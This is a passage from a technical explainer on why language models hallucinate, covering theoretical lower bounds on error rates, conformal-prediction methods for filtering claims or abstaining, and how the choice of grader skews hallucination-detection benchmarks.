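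Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people absent from the model's training data. The model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of them, so no date exceeds the threshold of $1/364$ and the model classifies the true date as invalid. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. Doubling this gives 20%. Subtracting $2/364$, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid, leaves a minimum hallucination rate of 19.5%, less any miscalibration.

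In practice nobody knows the share of unseen people, so the OpenAI researchers estimate it from the share $s$ of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For arbitrary facts and $N$ training examples, they prove with 99% confidence that

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - d$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With $s = 20\%$, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the minimum is 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.0% for 100 million. They also prove that a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% is possible in the larger case. So for this idealised kind of fact the theory gives nearly an exact rate.

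The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. The version for arbitrary facts also assumes that there is one way to write each fact and that no answer gives a clue to another. Because of the assumption about users' questions, the 20% figure applies to a set of questions in which famous people come up as often as they do in the training data. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

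Training tends to make $d$ small. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the model's text exceeded the threshold more or less often than real text does, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's score, so training pushes the model to reduce the difference. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works internally or on its writing one word at a time.

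Some minimums in the theory fall as models improve. For example, older models that predicted each word from only the previous two could not reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If the sentence begins with "She" half the time and "He" the other half, such a model is wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence does not have this minimum. DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" seems similar, because DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts them correctly.

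### Simulations with controlled training data

To test the monofact bound, researchers need to know how often every fact appears in the training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, generated their own data from film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and they varied how often the facts repeated. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before, on 10,000 statements at a time.

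As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have come close to 100%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose, but a forecast based on the monofact rate alone would have overestimated the hallucination rate by a factor of two. Miao and Kearns didn't strictly check the inequality. They found that the strength of the relationship varied a lot with the model and the data, and used the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

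They also fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, and lower monofact rates again went with fewer hallucinations. They then deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating some examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40% without lowering accuracy. In the GPT-2 models, the same repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. These results support the idea that a model can hallucinate less by giving up calibration, but the formula does not predict the size of the change, or even its direction in GPT-2.

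Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, noticed that a discovery is also a statement missing from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could hardly ever make one, because it would have no reason to favour a true unseen statement over a false one. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. Among the frontier statements that a model generates, they prove that

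$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\leq\; \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If every candidate has a 10% chance of being true, the model makes on average nine hallucinations for each discovery, compared with one if the chance is 50%. Ignoring the correction terms, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output is at least $\alpha(1-\rho)\hat m$ and at most $\beta\hat m$, where $\rho$ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With $\hat m = 20\%$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that share is between 1% and 10%.

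Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. Across training sets of equal size, they varied the monofact rate, the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. The test materials first appeared in a database in 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models recovered more of these materials as the monofact rate rose, and a similar experiment with edits to DNA sequences gave the same result. When the researchers instead tested the models on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together.

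The trend remained when they held the variety of chemical combinations constant, so variety alone doesn't explain it. It disappeared when they repeated the later stage of training three or five times, which made calibration worse at high monofact rates. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test its numerical bounds, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate. The experiments also use a looser sense of monofact (a combination of elements instead of a single fact), and a proposal counts as a discovery only if it exactly matches a recorded answer. Still, the results suggest that removing rare facts to reduce hallucinations might also make a model less useful for research.

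### Hallucinations about facts the model has seen

The monofact bound doesn't explain invented references, since most real references appear many times. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on limited memory. They consider a model that has seen every true fact and only has to tell those facts from false statements. The facts follow no pattern, so the model has to use some of its limited memory to store information about each one.

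One might expect a model that is short of memory to become vaguely unsure of everything, or to forget some facts. Guo and Li prove that neither is the most efficient use of its memory. They score the model by log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes and is close to how developers train language models. The best strategy is to give all the true facts the same high confidence, give most false statements a confidence of zero, and give a share $q$ of the false statements the same high confidence as the facts. The memory needed per fact is

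$$b = \log_2\frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 2^{-b}$$

With five bits per fact, the model confidently accepts one false statement in 32, and with ten bits, one in 1,024. This rate is a fraction of all possible false statements, which makes it look small. If the model is asked about all 365 possible birthdays for a person it knows nothing about, and accepts each date independently with probability $1/1024$, it will accept at least one of them about 30% of the time.

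Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help here, because the accepted falsehoods have exactly the same confidence as the facts. A system could instead reject some true facts and use the memory it saves to reject more falsehoods. If it wrongly rejects a share $u$ of the facts, the memory it needs per fact is

$$b = (1-u)\log_2\frac{1-u}{q} + u\log_2\frac{u}{1-q}$$

With five bits per fact, rejecting a fifth of the true facts lowers $q$ from 3.1% to about 0.7%. Lowering $q$ to zero would require unlimited memory or rejecting everything.

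Guo and Li trained small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones, and they used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned on random numbers or on the numbers that identify books, used 14% to 22% more than the minimum. The formula therefore describes these models fairly well, but applying it to a commercial model would require knowing how much memory that model devotes to a given kind of fact. This can't be worked out from the parameter count alone, because the models trained from scratch stored nearly two bits per parameter, while the fine-tuned ones stored about 0.2 bits for each parameter that fine-tuning adjusted.

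### Producing anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed calibration from Kalai and Vempala's theory altogether. They call the probability that a model produces something absent from its training data its innovation rate, $g$. A model trained only on true statements can't hallucinate without innovating. They prove that the reverse is nearly always true as well. If at most $K$ statements are true and $|U|$ statements are unseen, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

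$$r \;\geq\; g\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

Suppose there are a million unseen statements for each true one. With $\delta = 1\%$, a model that produces unseen statements 10% of the time hallucinates at least 9.999% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't remove this minimum as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. Miscalibration lowers the minimum only if it makes the model produce them less often.

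That conclusion assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. But a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it has never seen, and the assumption also fails for the unseen statements that make up the frontier of Uzunoglu and colleagues. To check how much the assumption matters, Das and Srivastava used simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that judges didn't recognise as a review closely tracked the innovation rate. But a garbled review is a different fault from a false statement, so this is weak evidence about factual errors in modern models. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucinations while leaving the model free to innovate.

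### An error for every possible model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu and colleagues make the broader claim that every computable language model hallucinates. They use diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) sets out the steps. We number all the models in some computable list, number all the questions, and write down each model's answer to each question. We then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on.

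| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 1 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer, by construction | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. If we keep going back through the list as the questions continue, each model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

The proof gives no useful rate, because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A model that is wrong only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only seven in the first million questions. The proof also chooses the correct answers to make the models fail, whereas real facts such as birthdays and chemical formulas are not chosen that way. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set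 of correct answers makes every model wrong infinitely often, but it also argues that such errors can be made too rare to matter.

### Which systems escape the bounds

The OpenAI researchers reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. They describe a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because ordinary text doesn't consist mostly of people admitting ignorance.

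This sense of calibration differs from the agreement between confidence and accuracy described in the first section. A chatbot that declines whenever it is unsure is poorly calibrated in the theorems' sense, but its confidence may still match its accuracy. If we ignore the small corrections, Kalai and Vempala's bound implies that a model with a monofact rate of 20% and a hallucination rate of 5% must have a miscalibration of at least 15 points. For most users, the low hallucination rate would be worth that miscalibration.

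Post-training makes this exchange possible, because developers no longer reward the model only for predicting text. Both papers by Kalai and his co-authors cite as evidence OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. But OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration. The bounds also can't explain why chatbots still hallucinate after post-training. The OpenAI researchers explain that with a separate argument, that most tests reward guessing.

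A model that can look things up doesn't have to rely on memory alone. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it can check, and Guo and Li likewise note that an external database removes the limit on memory. Searching still doesn't guarantee truthful answers, because a model may guess when a search finds nothing, and a search doesn't help it count letters.

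Even for base models, outsiders can't calculate the minimum without the training data. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's, and Das and Srivastava note that the training data of commercial models is rarely available. A developer with access would still have to decide which sentences state the same fact and count how often each fact appears across a vast body of text. Many developers also delete duplicate text before training, which may increase the share of facts that appear once. Using more data doesn't necessarily reduce that share, because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, in many natural collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows.

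### Detection requires examples of errors

The proof by Karbasi and colleagues mentioned earlier, on whether software could learn to detect hallucinations, belongs to a related branch of theory. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), they imagine a detector that receives an endless series of examples and has to decide whether a model ever produces anything false. The detector may change its answer, but it must eventually settle on the correct one. They prove that if all the examples are true statements, this is as hard as identifying an unknown language from correct sentences alone, which is impossible for many collections of languages.

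Suppose, for example, that the true statements are "1 is allowed", "2 is allowed" and so on, either without end or up to some unknown limit. A model outputs such a statement for every number. The detector has received true examples up to 50. If it treats 50 as the limit and flags the model as hallucinating, the next example may be 51. If it then reverses its verdict, 51 may be the limit, and so on. Whatever rule the detector follows, some series of true examples will leave it permanently wrong or make it reverse its verdict endlessly.

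One labelled error, such as "51 is not allowed", would settle the question. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible if the detector receives both true and false examples with correct labels. This resembles a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, Gold's method is to list the possible languages in order and always choose the first one that agrees with every label so far. Eventually, some label contradicts each wrong language listed before the right one. The theorem sets no limit on how many labels this takes, so a developer can't use it to work out how many answers to grade.

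## Can a method guarantee that hallucinations stay below a chosen rate?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the kind of confidence threshold described in the first section, and a developer can use it to work out how many answers to grade. It works even for a badly calibrated model, because it doesn't rely on the model's probabilities being accurate.

### A threshold from ranked scores

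Suppose a courier company predicts when each parcel will arrive, and wants to promise a latest arrival time that it will meet for 90% of parcels. It takes 99 past deliveries as its calibration set and scores each one by how many minutes after the predicted time the parcel came. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th, say 25 minutes, as its threshold. If it promises that each new parcel will come no later than 25 minutes after the predicted time, it will keep the promise 90% of the time.

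The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new parcel is the same kind of delivery as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores (ignoring ties). The new score is no larger than the 90th smallest old score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, and the probability of that is 90/100.

For $n$ calibration items and an error limit $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

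$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad 1-\alpha \;\leq\; P\big(s_{\text{new}} \leq s_{(k)}\big) \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The predictions don't have to be good. A company with poor predictions might get a threshold of three hours, and it would keep its promise just as often, though customers would find it less useful. The rule also sets a minimum sample, because $k$ can't exceed $n$. A 1% limit takes at least 99 graded items, and a 0.1% limit takes 999.

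### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this to long answers. Their system splits an answer into claims, deletes the ones that seem least certain, and joins the rest into a new answer. To judge how certain a claim is, they had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of those answers contained the claim.

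The score of a graded answer is the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim:

$$s_i = \min\{t : \text{every claim in answer } i \text{ with a count of at least } t \text{ is correct}\}$$

Suppose a biography has five claims, which appear in 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1 of the extra answers, and only the claim that appears in 3 is false. Keeping only the claims that appear in 4 or more leaves a correct biography, so its score is 4. If the false claim had appeared in all five extra answers, the system could have avoided it only by deleting every claim. The $k$-th smallest score in the calibration set becomes the threshold for new answers. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 90% of all filtered answers, including any that the filter empties, will then contain no false claim.

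Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three sets. They graded GPT-4's claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in earlier grading by crowd-workers.

| Questions | Answers with no false claim before filtering | After filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% to 30% | about 80% | about half |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
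| Mathematics problems (MATH) | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

Most biographies lost around half their claims, so the system did not reach 80% just by removing every claim from the hardest ones. One mathematics problem asked for $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong, and the filter deleted that step, leaving the reader to work out the term. In another case, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only a blues guitarist of that name, so the reader no longer learned that the name was ambiguous.

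### Declining to answer

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used graded examples to decide whether a model should answer at all. They took Gemini Pro's answer at a temperature of zero, drew ten more samples, and had Gemini count how many matched it. The system declines if the count is below a threshold $\lambda$. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which

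$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

where $W(\lambda)$ is the number of wrong answers that the system would have given to the $n$ calibration questions. With 99 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold may let through nine wrong answers. The added 1 allows for the new question being one that the system gets wrong.

This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. The difference was large on the trivia set TriviaQA, with a 10% limit and 800 graded questions:

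| How the system scores confidence | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of matches, from Gemini's probabilities for each number | 7% | 65% | 20% |
| Probability of the answer itself | 6% | 54% | 14% |
| Plain count of matches | 0% | 100% | No answers |

The last column comes from dividing the published averages. All three versions kept to the limit, but one in five of the first version's answers was wrong. The plain count met the limit only by declining every question. This implies that answering only when all ten samples matched would still have produced wrong answers to about a tenth of all questions or more. These look like consistent errors, which no threshold on agreement can remove.

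A limit on the error rate among answered questions would be more useful, but it is harder to prove. The existing proof relies on the fact that raising the threshold never adds wrong answers. But raising it can increase the share of given answers that are wrong, if it removes a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe related methods that can allow for this but need a larger safety margin.

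The choice of score matters more for long answers. On puzzles about when a person could have visited some place, with a 5% limit on hallucinations, the system declined 33% of the questions when it used the average number of matches as its score and 61% when it used the answer's probability. With either score, it gave wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all questions.

### Averages over questions and calibration sets

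These guarantees hold on average, not for each question. Suppose 80% of the questions to a medical chatbot concern common drugs and 20% concern rare ones. If 97% of its answers about common drugs and 62% of its answers about rare drugs are free of errors, then 90% of all its answers are, and the chatbot meets a 10% limit on faulty answers. Someone who asks about a rare drug still has a 38% chance of getting a faulty answer.

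Developers can vary the threshold by prompt or by group. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the guarantee to subgroups of prompts, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt, which gave more even results than a single threshold on questions about inventions and landmarks. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates each group on its own graded answers, so small groups get stricter thresholds and keep fewer claims. For example, under the ranking rule, a group with nine graded answers and a 10% limit must use the strictest of its nine scores.

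The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Mohri and Hashimoto split each set of 50 questions in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average came very close to the target, but results for single splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 questions. With 99 independent calibration items and a 10% limit, the true error rate of a given threshold has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/101}$, or about three points. A developer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold could easily end up with an error rate of 13%.

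### Empty answers and fallible graders

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on models given a reference text and found that strict targets left many answers empty. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) gives figures for systems that search for evidence before answering. With a 95% target, the share of answers that kept any claims ranged from 17%, for GPT-6 Luna on Google searches, to 60%, for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia. For Llama on Google searches, filtering raised the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported from 65% to 91%, but only 21% of its answers were non-empty. Counting the empty answers as successes would raise the 91% to 98%.

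The limit also applies only to what the grader marks as an error. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that their proof works for any standard of correctness, including the verdicts of an automated fact-checker. If the fact-checker is inaccurate, the guarantee still holds for its verdicts but not for the true error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their graders by hand on 100 answers to the puzzles. Two measures of word overlap made 45 and 13 mistakes, so they used Gemini instead, with a cut-off that produced four mistakes. They calculate that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points above the measured one, so a 5% limit on measured errors could allow a true rate of 10%. As with published rates, detecting such a gap requires a separate check of the grader.

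### When the questions or the settings change

The guarantee may not hold when new answers differ from those used for calibration. Chen and colleagues simulated such a change by replacing some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The share of filtered answers without errors dropped sharply, to below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored that share, but it required a much stricter threshold, which left many more answers empty.

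The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. They used multiple-choice questions, for which the system returns a shortlist of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. An option makes the shortlist if its score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

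Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is right. Its score is 0.8, so it makes the shortlist if the threshold is 0.85. At a temperature of 0.5 its probability falls to about 0.1 and its score rises to about 0.9, so the same threshold excludes it.

In one test on the question set MMLU-Pro, Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small models at a temperature of 0.5 with heavy quantization. Shortlists calibrated under the same settings included the right option 90.2% of the time, but shortlists calibrated under other settings included it only 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% at worst. For some combinations of model and question set, a mismatch in settings did little harm or made the shortlists longer than necessary. The experiment doesn't cover open-ended answers, but a company that rents a model could face the same problem if the provider changes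 such settings to save memory.

### Adjusting the threshold

A mild change in the questions weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. If no kind of question is more than $\rho$ times as common among the new questions as in the calibration source, the error limit rises from $\alpha$ to at most $\rho\alpha$. *COFT* (2026), which concerns fair reasoning instead of hallucination, tested this with a 90% target. Coverage, the share of cases in which the guarantee held, was 91% on familiar prompts, 88% on prompts in a different style and 87% on different topics. The estimated values of $\rho$ for the two changed sets were 1.3 and 1.4, which put the minimum coverage at 87% and 86%. If the new questions include a kind that the calibration source never produces, $\rho$ is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

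*C-GRPO* (2026) uses another measure of change, the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It calibrated a Qwen model on school arithmetic and tested it on other subjects, up to the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Coverage there stayed well above the theoretical minimum, so the minimum was too loose to predict the actual coverage.

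Other methods try to restore the original limit. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt. For example, if rare drugs made up 20% of the calibration set but half of the new questions, each rare-drug example would count 2.5 times. The paper reports more reliable coverage than the standard method on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The weighting works only if the calibration set contains questions like the new ones, and if questions that look alike are about equally hard for the model.

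To handle changes of setting, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately for each setting and use the most cautious threshold. This protects against any setting on their list, but not against one they left out, and it makes the shortlists longer. They also tried inferring the current setting from the model's output, which can be more cautious still.

A third approach updates the threshold after every answer. Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed limit with a working limit $\alpha_t$:

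$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, an error lowers the working limit by 1.8 points and a right answer raises it by 0.2, so the two balance when one answer in ten is wrong. *Green SARC* (2026) used this to predict the costs of AI agents, after calibrating on short conversations and moving to long ones. The fixed threshold had become too cautious, with 98.8% coverage for a 90% target, and the updates brought coverage back to 90.0%. But a system learns the cost of a task as soon as the task ends. To learn whether an answer was a hallucination, somebody has to keep grading.

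### Calibrating a new model

Replacing the model changes both the answers and the scores given to their claims. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had graded, then applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods met the target with Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they gave different results with other models.

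To keep the guarantee, a developer therefore has to grade a new calibration set for each new model, consisting of that model's own answers to its users' questions. For a 0.1% limit, this means at least 999 answers, or about 20,000 claims if each answer contains 20. The grader also has to recognise the new model's errors, which is harder if the model answers questions that no available expert can check.

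## Do the measures measure what they claim to?

A conformal guarantee covers only what the grader marks as an error, and published rates and AUROC figures depend on the grading too. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, whereas reliability is the degree to which repeating the test gives similar results. AA-Omniscience seems very reliable. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions in version 1.1 and found a correlation of 0.991. But both sets of questions use the same format, grader and formula, so a fault in any of these would affect both scores.

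Researchers can test a measure's validity by comparing it with careful human judgement or with other measures of the same property. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence, because two measures can have the same flaw.

### A grader that penalised long answers

To score a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. Many have let software decide by counting shared words. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, the score is

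$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

and an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. Suppose the reference answer to the Ebola question is "2019" and a model writes "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019". Only one word matches, so the score is $2/(9+1)$, or 0.2, and this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "19 December 2019" and the model writes "19 December 2021", the score is $4/6$, or 0.67, and the wrong answer passes.

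*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini grader with human judgement. Three people judged 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to real Google searches. Both automatic graders caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both would probably do better in ordinary use.

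The choice of grader greatly changed how good the detectors appeared to be. These are AUROC values for the Mistral model on the Google searches:

| Detector | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (from hidden states) | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Eigenscore (from hidden states) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own tokens) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

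Semantic entropy moved from last of these four to first. Perplexity had the largest fall in the study, which the paper reports as 45.9%. That figure divides the difference by the new score; as a share of the old score, the fall is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.5. With a Llama model, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on average under the new grader.

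Answer length explains much of the difference. ROUGE-L scored answers of more than 100 tokens below 0.3 whether or not they were right, and Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89 for the Mistral model. A detector that mainly responds to length will therefore appear to detect hallucinations when ROUGE-L is the grader. The researchers also repeated the sentences in the model's answers without changing any facts. Under ROUGE-L, AUROC on the Google searches rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after four repetitions.

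Length does contain some real information, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Under the GPT-4o-mini grader, and with worked examples in the prompt, the average length of a model's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral and 0.72 for Llama. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 and 0.77, a modest gain for a method that needs a second language model to compare meanings. (The *Nature* experiments on semantic entropy used GPT-4 as the grader for short answers, so they did not depend on word overlap.)

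Even with the better grader, *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, so a detector is marked correct when it flags "I don't know".

### What researchers count as a hallucination

Kim and colleagues examined how often researchers fail to separate uncertain errors from confident ones. They audited 91 papers about text models with "hallucination" in the title, published between 2021 and 2025 at five major conferences (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP). Of these, 32 (35%) use the word to mean a confident or plausible error, 36 any factual error, 19 a departure from a source text, and four a contradiction within a response. The audit classifies 55 of the 91, including *The Illusion of Progress*, as treating all incorrect output alike.

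Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers, before telling them the hypothesis. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered. The question covered both doubt that a model expresses and uncertainty that software estimates, so the 23 may not all have had the same distinction in mind. Still, the gap suggests that many researchers publish measurements without making a distinction they consider important.

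### Asking the same question in other words

To separate kinds of error, Kim and colleagues take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in ways that add no hints. Their full test combines 30 paraphrases, three short instructions and five sampling settings, which makes 450 combinations. The question's label depends on all the responses:

- If at least one response is correct, the error is a *semantic illusion*.
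- If none is correct but at least one admits doubt, the label is *expressed uncertainty*.
- If every response is wrong and none admits doubt, the error is a *confabulation*.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

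Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite case, a wrong answer that changes with the random seed. If a model dates the Ebola vaccine to 2021 on one run and 2019 on the next, the error is a confabulation in their sense, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion.

Running 450 combinations for every question would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues checked how many paraphrases the labels need. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

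$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two sets of labels agree on 90% of questions and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. Labels based on about ten paraphrases reached a kappa of about 0.8 with labels based on all 30, but the ten were among those 30, so some agreement was guaranteed. Stable labels are evidence of reliability, but they may not measure what the researchers think they do.

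Kim and colleagues interpret a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but applies it inconsistently. That is less certain, because a model can also get some paraphrases right by guessing. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right each time has a 40% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten tries, and a 79% chance in 30. The researchers confirmed that the paraphrases did not make the correct answer more likely on average, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses.

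The labels are defined by a model's responses, but they also predict how well some repair methods work. Kim and colleagues tested methods that use uncertainty to decide which answers to change. These methods were given only the original question, not the paraphrases, yet they corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. The labels may therefore help developers choose a repair method, even if they don't establish what knowledge a model has.

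### The errors that detectors miss

Kim and colleagues reran 14 published detection methods on trivia and SimpleQA questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the questions once with plain instructions and once with an added invitation to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The miss rates below are averages over the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty.

| | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |
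|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrongly answered questions, plain instructions | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| Share that detectors missed | 36% | 23% | 34% |
| Share of wrongly answered questions, with the invitation | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Share that detectors missed | 36% | 31% | 50% |

With the added instruction, most of the confabulations became expressed uncertainty, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. An overall miss rate of about 35% would obscure that higher rate. The detectors also gave their highest average score to expressed uncertainty, at 0.57, compared with 0.42 for each of the two kinds of hallucination. Kim and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty, and that a detector can appear effective just by flagging it.

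The data don't fully support this conclusion. The label depends on the model's answers to a question and its paraphrases, but the detector scores only the answer to the original wording. Suppose a model asserts "2021" in answer to the original question, says "I don't know" to one paraphrase, and never gives the right year. The question is then labeled as expressed uncertainty, but a detector that flags the original "2021" has caught a confident error. The results do suggest that detectors work better when a slight change of prompt makes the model admit doubt. To show that detectors mainly flag doubt, the researchers would have to separate the original answers that expressed doubt from those that did not.

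The figure of one half is also rough. Miss rates for confabulations varied widely among the seven detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, and these confabulations made up only 4% of the wrongly answered questions. Both models are small by current standards, and all the questions have short answers.

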